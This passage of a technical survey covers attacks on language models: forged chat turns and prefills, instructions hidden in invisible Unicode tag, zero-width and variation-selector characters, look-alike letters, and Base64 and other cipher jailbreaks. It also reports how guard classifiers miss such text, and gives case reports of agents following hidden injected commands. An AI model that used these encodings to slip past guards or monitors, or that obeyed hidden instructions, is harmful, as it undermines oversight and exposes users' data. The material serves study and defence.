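Cosine similarity, the usual measure, ignores vector length and led to poor substitutes for the chat markers on some models. In Llama 3.3, special tokens' embeddings have an average length of 0.006, compared with 0.816 for ordinary tokens. Attacks using the closest substitutes succeeded about as often as those using real markers, but somewhat more distant substitutes could fail badly. On Phi-4, the attack's success rate fell by 33.9 points when the team's similarity score dropped from 83.1% to 77.1%.

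Safe parsing would not stop these substitutes either, since ordinary text can produce them. Several look like under-trained tokens, which also tend to have short embeddings, so a repair tool such as GlitchPatch might remove some of them as a side effect. But finding a substitute requires access to the model's embeddings, so deletion or safe parsing may be enough to keep forged markers out of a closed model's chat window. The team tested substitutes only on its own server, because the online platforms weren't deleting anything.

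Fine-tuning can make a model less vulnerable to forged turns. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna 7B on examples of their own attacks and tested it on held-out examples. After 20 passes through the training data, no attack succeeded more than 6.4% of the time, compared with up to 89.4% before. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. They call this loss significant, though it is about 4%. SafeDecoding, a defence that barely helped against forged openings, lowered the score further, to 5.93. The more serious limitation is that the training and test examples used the same kinds of attack, so the defence may not work as well against MetaBreak, a later attack that arranges its forged turns differently.

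### Caller-supplied turns in 2026

Providers can also restrict what callers write as the assistant. The simplest abuse is a prefill, in which the caller writes the start of the reply and the model continues it. In 2025 Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling as a "powerful technique" for getting output in a fixed format. By April 2026 Claude 4.6 and later models no longer supported it on any of the main cloud platforms, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). A request with a prefill now returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

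Anthropic also checks earlier turns on its newest models. According to its help article *Preserved thinking*, it does this to guard against distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs and reasoning. The API returns the model's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the caller sends back with the next message. If the caller has changed anything before a block, the request fails by default, but the caller can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead. The API also accepts, as plain text, a turn written by another company's model, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* page for developers. A caller therefore still seems able to insert an invented assistant turn in the middle of a conversation, as long as no thinking block depends on it.

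OpenAI's rules are looser for earlier assistant turns than for prefill. OpenAI writes in its API reference that assistant messages "are presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", which describes a presumption rather than a check. Callers can also add such messages to a conversation that OpenAI stores. Trend Micro, a security company, cites an OpenAI engineer who told developers that the company did not plan to allow prefill because it could be used to get around safety measures.

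Kien Do's *Sockpuppeting*, published in April 2026 by TrendAI, Trend Micro's research arm, tested prefills on eleven models from four providers. The API blocked the attempt for three models, and the other eight, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, were at least partly vulnerable. The highest reported success rate was 15.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These were already older models at the time, and no one appears to have published MetaBreak results for their successors.

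Limits in an API don't apply to someone who downloads the weights and writes the whole prompt. Open-weight models have to rely mainly on their internal safeguards, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. In small models, these safeguards are often weak against prefills. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tried three easily written prefills per request and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 22% on Gemma 7B, 90% on Llama 3.1 8B and 99% on Qwen3 8B.

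## Invisible and look-alike characters

Some Unicode characters change what a model receives while the text on screen looks the same or nearly the same, which makes them harder to spot than a forged chat marker written in plain text. Attackers can use them to disguise words so that a guard doesn't recognize them, to pass a hidden message to the target model, or to add meaningless tokens that weaken its refusals.

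### Five kinds of character

Zero-width characters take up no space on screen. Some control whether neighbouring letters join, and the zero-width space marks a point where a line may break. Unicode's 256 variation selectors set the version of the character before them, such as the plain or coloured form of a check mark, and have no visible effect after an ordinary letter. Tag characters are invisible copies of the basic keyboard characters. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text, but today they serve only to build a few flag emoji, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*.

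Full-width letters and look-alikes are visible. Full-width letters are wide Latin letters that line up with Chinese and Japanese characters. Look-alikes, or homoglyphs, are letters from other alphabets that look almost the same as Latin letters.

NFKC, one of the four standard Unicode normalisation schemes, handles only one of the five kinds.

| Kind | Example | On screen | UTF-8 bytes | After NFKC |
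|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width character | Zero-width space, U+200B | Nothing | E2 80 8B | Unchanged |
| Variation selector | U+E0121 | Nothing | F3 A0 84 A1 | Unchanged |
| Tag character | Tag version of A, U+E0041 | Nothing | F3 A0 81 81 | Unchanged |
| Full-width letter | Full-width A, U+FF21 | A wide A | EF BC A1 | Ordinary A |
| Look-alike | Cyrillic A, U+0410 | An ordinary-looking A | D0 90 | Unchanged |

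NFKC replaces a character when Unicode's tables list it as a variant of another. It converts the full-width A to the Latin A but leaves the Cyrillic A unchanged, because the Cyrillic A belongs to a different alphabet and replacing it would corrupt Russian text.

Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and format characters had no visible effect when tested in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Some of those 130 may still show up in certain browsers or text editors.

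### From a tag letter to tokens

Unicode numbers the tag characters by adding the hexadecimal number E0000 to the ordinary character's code. The code for A is 41, so its tag version is E0041. To store this number, UTF-8 splits its binary form into groups of 3, 6, 6 and 6 bits and puts a fixed prefix in front of each group:

011 | 100000 | 000001 | 000001 → F3 A0 81 81

The tag version of B is encoded as the bytes F3 A0 81 82, and the tag version of C as F3 A0 81 83. Every letter has the same first three bytes, and its last byte is the ordinary letter's code plus hexadecimal 40. Text hidden in tag characters is therefore written in a simple substitution alphabet, and a byte-level tokenizer passes all of it on to the network.

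The network must have learned in training which hidden characters correspond to which ordinary ones, because the byte for an ordinary A (41 in hexadecimal) isn't among the four bytes that encode a hidden A. Cisco's explanation, that the tokenizer splits hidden text back into tags and the original characters, is too simple.

Models may have learned to read tag characters partly from the emoji for the flag of England. The emoji consists of a black flag, the tag letters g, b, e, n and g, and a closing tag, and the text around it often mentions England. Pages about Unicode also list each tag character next to the letter it copies, and articles about hidden text have added more examples since 2024. Because the offset between a letter's code point and its tag character's is constant, a model that has learned some of the letters might be able to infer the rest. This explanation is plausible, but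 nobody appears to have tested it.

The number of tokens depends on which byte sequences the tokenizer has learned to merge. A tokenizer with no relevant merges uses four tokens per tag letter, one that has merged F3 A0 81 uses two, and one with an entry for the whole character uses one. "Penguin" written in tag letters could therefore take from 7 to 28 tokens.

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts the tokens for each of the 256 variation selectors. The Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral tokenizers use four tokens for 240 of them (93.75%), because UTF-8 stores those selectors in four bytes and the tokenizers encode them one byte at a time. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokenizers use four tokens for 92.19%.

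The study reports three tokens for 91.02% of the selectors in Llama 3.1, but this count is probably too low because the researchers dropped the first token by mistake. Llama 3's vocabulary is based on an OpenAI vocabulary in which tokens 175 and 254 stand for the single bytes F3 and A0. The published sequences for GPT-4 start with 175 and 254, while those for Llama 3.1 start with 254. Without F3, the remaining bytes do not encode a character.

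### An invisible adversarial suffix

Gao and colleagues built invisible jailbreak suffixes from variation selectors. Like GCG's suffixes, these are meaningless strings that make a compliant reply more likely, and they contain no hidden message.

The search starts by appending a random string of selectors to a harmful question, 1,200 of them for Llama 3.1 and 800 for the other models. At each of 10,000 steps, it changes ten neighbouring selectors and keeps the change if it makes a chosen opening token, such as "Sure" or "Here", more likely to start the reply. When a suffix works, the researchers reuse it and its opening token as the starting point for questions where no suffix has worked yet, for up to five rounds.

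This search has fewer options than one over ordinary tokens. Among the four-byte selectors, the first two bytes never change and the third takes only four values, so most of the variation is in the last byte. That may be why the suffixes have to be so long.

The table gives success rates on 50 questions from AdvBench.

| Model | Question alone | With random selectors | With a searched suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
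| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

A response counted only if the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave it the top score of 10. The researchers could draw several responses to each question, so the rates reflect the best of several attempts. Vicuna tended to give a harmful answer within three attempts, and Llama 2 and Mistral within ten.

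The search matters, because random selectors were much less effective. The invisible characters only hide the suffix from a human reviewer, who can still see the harmful question. They don't make the attack stronger, since a visible attack in an earlier study had already reached 100% success on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral.

Hiding the suffix would be more useful in a prompt injection, where the victim may look over a document before giving it to a model. In the team's test, all four models carried out an injected task in all 50 prompts with the suffix, and in at most 12% of prompts without it. However, the injected instruction itself was visible, and the search had optimised for "Spam", one of the two answers the injected task allowed.

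The search needs the log-probability of a chosen token at the start of the reply, but no gradients, so grey-box access could be enough. It also needs thousands of queries per question, and the team ran it only on open-weight models. A finished suffix is easier to deliver than an adversarial tokenization because it is made of ordinary Unicode characters, which survive copying and pasting. The suffix can pass through a text-only interface unless the service removes the selectors.

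### Guards that miss disguised text

A guard can miss a disguised request because it fails to recover the meaning, or because it recovers the meaning but still labels the request safe. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these failures in the open-weight guards Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard 7B.

The difference affects how to fix the guard. Suppose a guard should block requests about penguins but lets through a request with zero-width spaces between the letters. If nothing in the guard's internal vectors reflects penguins, the operator has to clean the text first or train the guard to interpret it. If the vectors do reflect penguins, the guard needs better training on which verdict to give.

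The team used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They encoded each request in nineteen ways: twelve ciphers and codes, reversed letters, reversed words, and five changes to the characters. The five changes were zero-width characters between the letters, tag characters, look-alikes, full-width letters, and combining marks, which add accents to letters. A visible sentence before each request named the encoding.

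They compared the logits of a guard's "safe" and "unsafe" labels to get its verdict. To find out what the guard had recovered from the encoded requests, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses one of the guard's internal vectors to score how harmful a request is. They trained it only on plain text, then applied it to the encoded requests. If it still scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones, the vectors probably carry some of the content.

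A probe can also succeed for other reasons, so the team added controls, which eliminated most of the apparent results.

| Control | Encodings that pass, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings that pass, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Comparison among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Probe must clearly beat its scores on encodings that the guard's base model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
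| Probe tested on requests that were not in its training set | 3 | 4 |

The length control matters because the harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and this difference remains after encoding. The main finding had appeared to be that Llama Guard recovered the content of 77 of 100 harmful requests in a simple letter-shifting cipher while blocking none. The base-model control removed this finding, because Llama Guard's base model could not decode that cipher at all.

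In a last control, the team put plain text after the sentence that announces an encoding. With the sentence for combining marks, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain requests, but only 25 of 100 harmful requests that contained the marks. The team excluded combining marks because WildGuard's verdicts on them were unreliable. This left look-alikes, zero-width characters and reversed word order for both guards. Reversed word order served only as a comparison, because it leaves the words intact.

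On zero-width text, Llama Guard missed 17 of the 100 harmful requests and WildGuard missed 29. The probe classified about 8 of Llama Guard's misses and about 7 of WildGuard's as recovered but not blocked. For look-alikes, the figures were 3 and 4, and their ranges across repeated random splits of the data included zero.

Even the zero-width result is weak evidence about the requests that the guards missed. A request counts as recovered if the probe scores it higher than 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding, so about a quarter of harmless requests also qualify. If the missed requests scored no higher than harmless ones, about 4 of Llama Guard's 17 and 7 of WildGuard's 29 would still count as recovered. WildGuard's result is therefore no better than chance. Llama Guard's is higher, but it ranged from 2 to 16 across the splits.

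Zhang and colleagues treat both figures as lower bounds, because a probe trained on half the requests misses some of the content. Their better-supported finding is that, on the whole, the guards' vectors carry harmful content from zero-width text. They did not test whether that content could have affected the verdict, but they propose doing so by removing the relevant direction from the vectors and checking whether the verdict changes.

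The block rates don't depend on the probe. The table gives them per 100 requests, with the rates for harmless requests calculated from the differences the study reports.

| Text | Llama Guard 3: harmful / harmless | WildGuard: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98 / 23 | 99 / 45 |
| Look-alikes | 92 / 39 | 75 / 23 |
| Zero-width | 83 / 29 | 71 / 23 |
| Combining marks | 79 / 42 | 25 / 5 |
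| Full-width | 85 / 53 | 0 / 0 |

The largest difference is for full-width text, where Llama Guard blocked 85 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none. Llama Guard also blocked more than half of the harmless full-width requests, so it may have blocked some of the 85 because they were full-width rather than because they were harmful. The probe results for full-width text failed the controls for both guards, so they can't explain the difference. The guards differ in base model, training data and objective, and the study did not isolate the effect of any of these or of the tokenizer.

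An operator can fix WildGuard's problem with full-width letters without knowing the cause. NFKC normalization converts these letters to plain ones, and WildGuard blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in plain text. NFKC would not help with tag characters, and neither guard blocked any of the requests written in them.

### Hidden text in products

In January 2024 the researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT would follow instructions written in tag characters. By August, Microsoft had fixed a related flaw in its Copilot assistant, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*.

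In September 2025 the security company FireTail tested six products. Cyber Security News and Android Authority reported that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek processed hidden tag text, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove it. FireTail told Google on 18 September, and Google replied that it would take no action. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, the researcher behind the test, describes a calendar invitation that appeared on screen as "Meeting." but that Gemini read out as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the organiser's name and the meeting link, even if the victim had not accepted the invitation.

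These results apply to particular apps, and the same model can behave differently elsewhere. *Amp Code*, a 2025 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that Claude, Gemini and Grok models all interpreted tag text as instructions. OpenAI seemed to be the only developer that removed the characters before they reached the model. An application built on Claude could therefore be vulnerable even if Anthropic's own app was not. Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp, which Rehberger assumed ran on Claude or Gemini, followed hidden instructions to find a secret key and send it out. Sourcegraph fixed this after a report in June 2025, apparently by cleaning the input.

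*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often five models, accessed through an API, followed hidden text. Each prompt contained a visible trivia question and a hidden instruction to give a different answer. The hidden text used either tag characters or a binary code of eight zero-width characters per letter. Some prompts also included a note on which characters were present or how to decode them. The table gives the share of responses that contained only the hidden answer, across all these conditions.

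| Model | Without tools | With a tool for running Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helps because a model can write a short program to decode the characters. But the high rates depend on the hints. When given no hints, models followed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and at most 11% with it. Graves put the decoding instructions in the system prompt, which an attacker who can only plant text in a web page usually can't change.

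Rehberger's demonstrations show that hidden text can still work without a decoding rule, but they are selected successes, so they don't show how often such an attack works. Rehberger improved the attack on Amp by placing the visible words "Do this now:" before the hidden text. Graves's hidden instructions instead competed with a visible question, which may partly explain the low rates.

With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions in the zero-width code but almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of the tag instructions and 48 to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suggests that tokenizers or training data explain the difference. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.2 is that OpenAI may still remove tag characters before they reach the model, as Rehberger reported.

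Products also differ in how they handle variation selectors. For *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), FireTail hid instructions in the selectors after an emoji. The attack worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but not on Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Claude. Gemini detected the unusual characters but could not decode them until the testers gave it the decoding rule. DeepSeek had been vulnerable to tag text a few months earlier, so a result for one kind of character doesn't carry over to another.

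Anthropic has since changed at least one of its products. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes how Rehberger used invisible characters to hide a command in a Skill, a file of instructions for an AI agent, and got Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to run it with automatic approval on. When he tried again on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. At about the same time, Skills on claude.ai lacked this protection.

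Invisible characters can also mislead the person who supervises an agent. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix for a flaw that let tabs or invisible characters hide part of a command in the approval dialog. Filtering the model's input would not prevent this if the agent wrote the command.

None of these comparisons covers the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026.

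### What a filter can safely remove

Deleting tag characters does little harm to legitimate text, though AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* warns that it would turn the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. It also warns that a single pass can fail in Java, as it can with chat markers, because Java stores each tag character as a pair of codes and an attacker can put one pair inside another. The filter must therefore repeat the deletion until the text stops changing.

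Deleting all zero-width characters would do more harm. Graves points out that several Indian scripts and many multi-part emoji need zero-width joiners. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside ordinary words. Variation selectors distinguish forms of some Chinese characters and styles of emoji. A service with users in many languages therefore needs rules that depend on context. For example, it could allow one selector after a character that has a listed variant but delete a run of 800 after a question mark.

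Simply counting tag characters works poorly compared with such rules. Cisco suggests an alert for more than ten tag characters in a text. The flag of England contains six, so two of these flags would trigger the alert, but a hidden command of ten letters would not. Rehberger's scanner looks for more than ten in a row, so the flags don't trigger it, but it also misses the ten-letter command.

An operator has to delete hidden text before the prompt reaches either the guard model or the target model. If the operator deletes it only from the guard's copy, the target still receives the hidden instruction and the guard cannot detect it.

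NFKC replaces characters instead of removing them. An operator can apply it only to the guard's copy of the prompt, so that the guard receives plain letters and the target receives the user's original text. Changing the target's copy too could damage legitimate prompts, since NFKC also turns x² into x2. The operator could also replace Cyrillic look-alikes in the guard's copy, but only when a word mixes Cyrillic and Latin letters.

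## Base64 and other ciphers

In a cipher attack, the attacker encodes a harmful request in Base64 or another code and asks the target model to decode and answer it. Base64, the best-known of these codes, lets email and web software carry images and other files as text. A filter that removes invisible characters and look-alikes doesn't affect the encoded request, which is written in ordinary letters and digits.

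### How encoding changes the tokens

Base64 cuts the bytes of a text into groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters. Three bytes therefore become four characters. The word "cat" is encoded like this:

011000 | 110110 | 000101 | 110100 → Y2F0

If someone puts an "a" in front, every later bit moves eight places and the groups no longer line up with the letters as before:

011000 | 010110 | 001101 | 100001 | 011101 | 00 → YWNhdA==

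Base64 encodes three bytes at a time as four characters, so the encoding of a word depends on its position in the text. For example, "cat" becomes Y2F0, but "acat" becomes YWNhdA==. The last group of "acat" is incomplete, so it is filled with zeros and the output is padded with equals signs. The two encodings have only the Y in common, because "a" and "c" share their first six bits. Putting three letters before "cat" keeps its encoding intact, so "thecat" becomes dGhlY2F0, with Y2F0 at the end. A blocklist would therefore need several patterns to catch one word.

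| Encoding | "cat" | "acat" | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Y2F0 | YWNhdA== | One character for six bits |
| Hexadecimal | 63 61 74 | 61 63 61 74 | Two digits for each byte |
| ROT13 | png | npng | Each letter moves 13 places in the alphabet |
| Caesar shift of 3 | fdw | dfdw | Each letter moves 3 places |
| Leetspeak | c47 | 4c47 | Digits replace letters of similar shape |

TokenBreak adds a letter to a word, which can remove the word's usual token but leaves most of its spelling intact. Encoding removes the familiar tokens from the whole request. The new tokens can also be misleading. For example, ROT13 turns "cat" into "png", which a tokenizer may well keep as a single token because it is the name of an image format.

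### Three conditions for success

An encoded request works only if the text arrives intact, the target can decode it, and neither the target's training nor a guard stops it. The success rate is then a product:

P(arrives) · P(decodes | arrives) · P(not stopped | decodes)

The codes in the table usually reach the model intact, because they survive copying, pasting and NFKC normalisation. Text-only access is enough, and the attacker doesn't have to know the tokenizer, whereas an adversarial tokenization of unchanged text requires a server that accepts token numbers. Base64 is case-sensitive, however. An uncased BERT guard turns Y2F0 into y2f0, which no longer decodes to "cat", so it could not recover the message even if it had learned Base64.

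A low attack success rate can result from failed decoding or from refusal, which makes the two harder to tell apart. An attack succeeds 9% of the time against a model that decodes 10% of requests and answers 90% of those, and also against one that decodes 90% and answers 10% of those. A successor to the first model may be much more vulnerable if it is better at decoding.

### Mismatched generalisation

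In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) used Base64 as their main example of mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pre-training, so a model may be able to follow instructions in a form in which it never learned to refuse them. Geh and colleagues later explained adversarial tokenization in the same way.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They encoded each request in Base64, asked for a reply in Base64, and sorted the replies by hand.

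| Model | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |

None of the three models answered more than 3% of the same requests in plain text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable, was the safest when requests were encoded because it could not read Base64. Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling alone would not solve the problem and might make it worse, since each new skill needs its own safety training.

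Even in 2023, refusals carried over to Base64 fairly well. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests and refused 88%, and Claude v1.3 answered none. The attack reached its higher success rates only when the reply was encoded too. Wei and colleagues suggest that the opening of a reply helps determine whether the model goes on to refuse. An opening in Base64 may be a weaker cue.

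Adding other jailbreak techniques to Base64 raised the success rate to as much as 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3. These figures are weaker evidence for mismatched generalisation because several of the added techniques exploit a different weakness, the conflict between following instructions and refusing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also tests the idea by combining techniques that a model resists individually, and has the same problem if any of them exploits that conflict. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, by Long, Peng and colleagues, instead uses language games, which change the form of a request but leave its meaning recoverable.

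GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, and 62% of its replies to them were unclear. Wei and colleagues thought GPT-5 might be able to follow them, but a 2024 study of ciphers found that GPT-4o already could.

### Which models decode, and which then refuse

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Base64 and ROT13 on three open-weight models from 2024. None could decode ROT13, and Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either. Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B could decode Base64, but the attack produced little harmful output. On 150 harmful requests, their average StrongREJECT scores were 0.139 and 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 20.9% and 17.8% of responses scored above 0.3. An attack that fills the prompt with invented examples of compliance did about twice as well on the same two models.

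The study mainly examined a tiny set of weights, at most about 0.001% of the total, that the models need to write harmful responses. Setting these weights to zero cut the Base64 scores to 0.016 and 0.027, although the team had identified the weights without using any encoded requests. A defence that acts on the writing of the reply doesn't have to recognise the request, so it may avoid part of the mismatch. The altered models also refused harmless requests more often, including requests for financial advice.

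Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, had already measured decoding separately from attack success. They used 50 requests from AdvBench and added a "priming sentence" to each, such as an instruction to list at least five points. Word substitution was their most effective single cipher. They replaced some words with others and gave the model a list of the replacements.

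| Model | Success with priming sentence, no cipher | Base64: decoded / success | Word substitution: decoded / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% / 10% | 98% / 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 86% / 46% | 92% / 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 78% / 44% | 82% / 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 0% / 16% | 90% / 88% |

Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of the Base64 requests, yet the judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted 16% of its replies as successes. The priming sentence may have revealed enough of the topic for the model to produce these replies, or the judge may have made mistakes. The attack on this model was much less effective with Base64 than with the priming sentence alone, and Base64 didn't help on Llama 3.1 70B either. It raised the success rate only on GPT-4o and Gemini.

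GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request but answered only 10% of them. It decoded 98% of the ROT13 requests and answered 24%. Wei and colleagues had expected that a later model would be able to decode ROT13. Handa and colleagues think that developers had added common ciphers to safety training, which would explain why GPT-4o resisted Base64 better than word substitution. When they layered two ciphers, the highest attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 40% to 78%. The other three models could hardly decode the layered text, and the highest success rates against them fell.

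In a separate test on harmless text, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded an average of 44.69% of strings in common ciphers, 24.58% in uncommon ones and 16.25% in new ones. The averages are low partly because half the strings were random characters, and the models did much worse on these than on real sentences. Context evidently helps a model guess the words it cannot decode, so it may understand a harmful request without recovering every word.

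Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, gave o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 1,583 harmful requests in nine ciphers, one cipher at a time. Three of the results show that how well a model decodes a cipher may not match how often the attack succeeds. The Vigenère cipher is a Caesar shift whose size changes from letter to letter.

| Cipher | Recovered | Success | Success ÷ recovered |
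|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 100% | 15.79% | 16% |
| Caesar | 99.62% | 27.16% | 27% |
| Vigenère | 44.85% | 15.16% | 34% |

Hexadecimal and Vigenère had almost the same success rate for different reasons. o4-mini decoded every hexadecimal request but refused most of them, while it decoded fewer than half of the Vigenère requests. The last column suggests that it was about twice as likely to answer a decoded Vigenère request as a decoded hexadecimal one, assuming that every success came from a fully decoded request. The requests also came inside a fictional story meant to weaken refusals, so the ciphers were not the only cause of the successes.

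Nguyen and colleagues then compared methods on 125 requests that o4-mini had refused in all nine ciphers. Base64 alone succeeded on 52.8% of them with DeepSeek-R1 and on none with o4-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The selection partly explains the zero for o4-mini, but DeepSeek-R1's rate shows how much reasoning models of the same period differed.

These results support a weaker version of mismatched generalisation than the name may suggest. Refusals carry over to encoded requests, on some models to most of them, but less reliably than the ability to decode does. They may carry over partly because a reasoning model often writes out the decoded request before it answers, so its context contains the request in the ordinary tokens that safety training covered. The evidence for this is mixed. In tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Nguyen and colleagues found that reasoning seemed to help against a single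 cipher, but with two or more stacked ciphers the model was more vulnerable with reasoning on than off.

### Refusals and nonsense

In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), models often said they had decoded a Base64 prompt and then carried out an unrelated task. Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to a request about breaking into a database. The study labels this a comprehension failure. Because the reply is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases would classify it as a successful attack, while one that only looks for harm would classify it as safe.

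A high refusal rate can mislead too. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in Base64. If it also refuses 80 of 100 harmless ones, it is reacting to the code and has shown no sign of recognising harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) therefore measures the difference

Δ = r_harmful − r_harmless

where r is the refusal rate. In this example, Δ is zero. The study tests four open-weight models with harmful and harmless requests in three forms: plain text, plain text inside the template that announces a code, and encoded text inside the same template. The middle form separates the effect of the announcement from that of the code.

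### How much ability survives the cipher

An attacker also needs the answer to be correct. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much accuracy Claude models lose under attack. The Anthropic team took 28 attacks, 19 of which use ciphers, and applied them to five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology. The questions were harmless, so refusals would seldom interfere. For each attack, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score. The relative loss is

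1 − accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack

The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the average loss across all five benchmarks. The losses for the middle four models are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | GPQA Diamond: plain → under attack | Mean relative loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 24.3% |
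| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 92.4% → 87.3% | 7.7% |

The loss shrinks steadily as the models improve. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, most of the remaining loss comes from a benchmark on planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The loss on the other four benchmarks averages 3.5%. Some of the improvement comes from longer reasoning, since Opus 4.6 lost 11.4% without maximum effort.

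These averages include the nine attacks without ciphers, which reduced performance very little for every model after Haiku 4.5. The effects of ciphers varied more. Base64, leetspeak and Morse code barely reduced the strongest models' performance, while a few elaborate ciphers still reduced it substantially for all of them.

Decoding seems to explain much of the difference. In GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, successful decoding correlated with accuracy at 0.793. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The correlation comes from one benchmark and three models, and a cipher that is hard to decode may also make a question harder in other ways.

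The more tokens an attack added to the prompt, the more accuracy the models lost, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across all attacks and 0.59 among the ciphers alone. On GPQA Diamond, the median attack added 2,226 tokens and the longest added 38,407. How unusual the tokens were, measured by how poorly Sonnet 4.5 could predict them, had no clear effect on accuracy.

Performance fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall, with average losses across the models of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a benchmark of biological knowledge. A preliminary test used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals as a research agent. An agent normally decodes its instructions once and then works in plain text, which a monitor could read, so the team tried to keep it in cipher throughout. These attempts and other attacks lowered its score by an average of 40%. ROT13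 lowered it by only 1.7%, but Morse code lowered it by 60.7%. With every cipher, the agent returned to plain text in at least part of its work.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on attacks making a model much less useful. This advice is sound for the models they tested, but those were all Claude models, and the results hold only if harmless questions are a fair substitute for harmful ones.

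### Guards and encoded requests

A cipher that preserves a model's ability still fails the attacker if the request is blocked. Zhu and colleagues tested evasion separately, using 25 harmful biology requests and the guard that Anthropic uses for its stronger models, which screens the prompt and the reply together. The guard caught nearly all the requests under most of the ciphers. Some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of requests past it, depending on the model, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The only attack that often evaded the guard with little loss of accuracy did not use a cipher.

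Smaller guards do much worse. *Unread or Unenforced?* reports that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard blocked at most 2 of 100 harmful requests in any of eight common ciphers. This fits Wei and colleagues' warning that a guard needs abilities similar to those of the model it protects, because a guard that cannot read Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's guard succeeds by reading the ciphers, screening the replies, or treating encoded text as suspicious. The test used only harmful requests, so it did not measure how often the guard would block harmless messages in the same ciphers.

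### Counting characters per token

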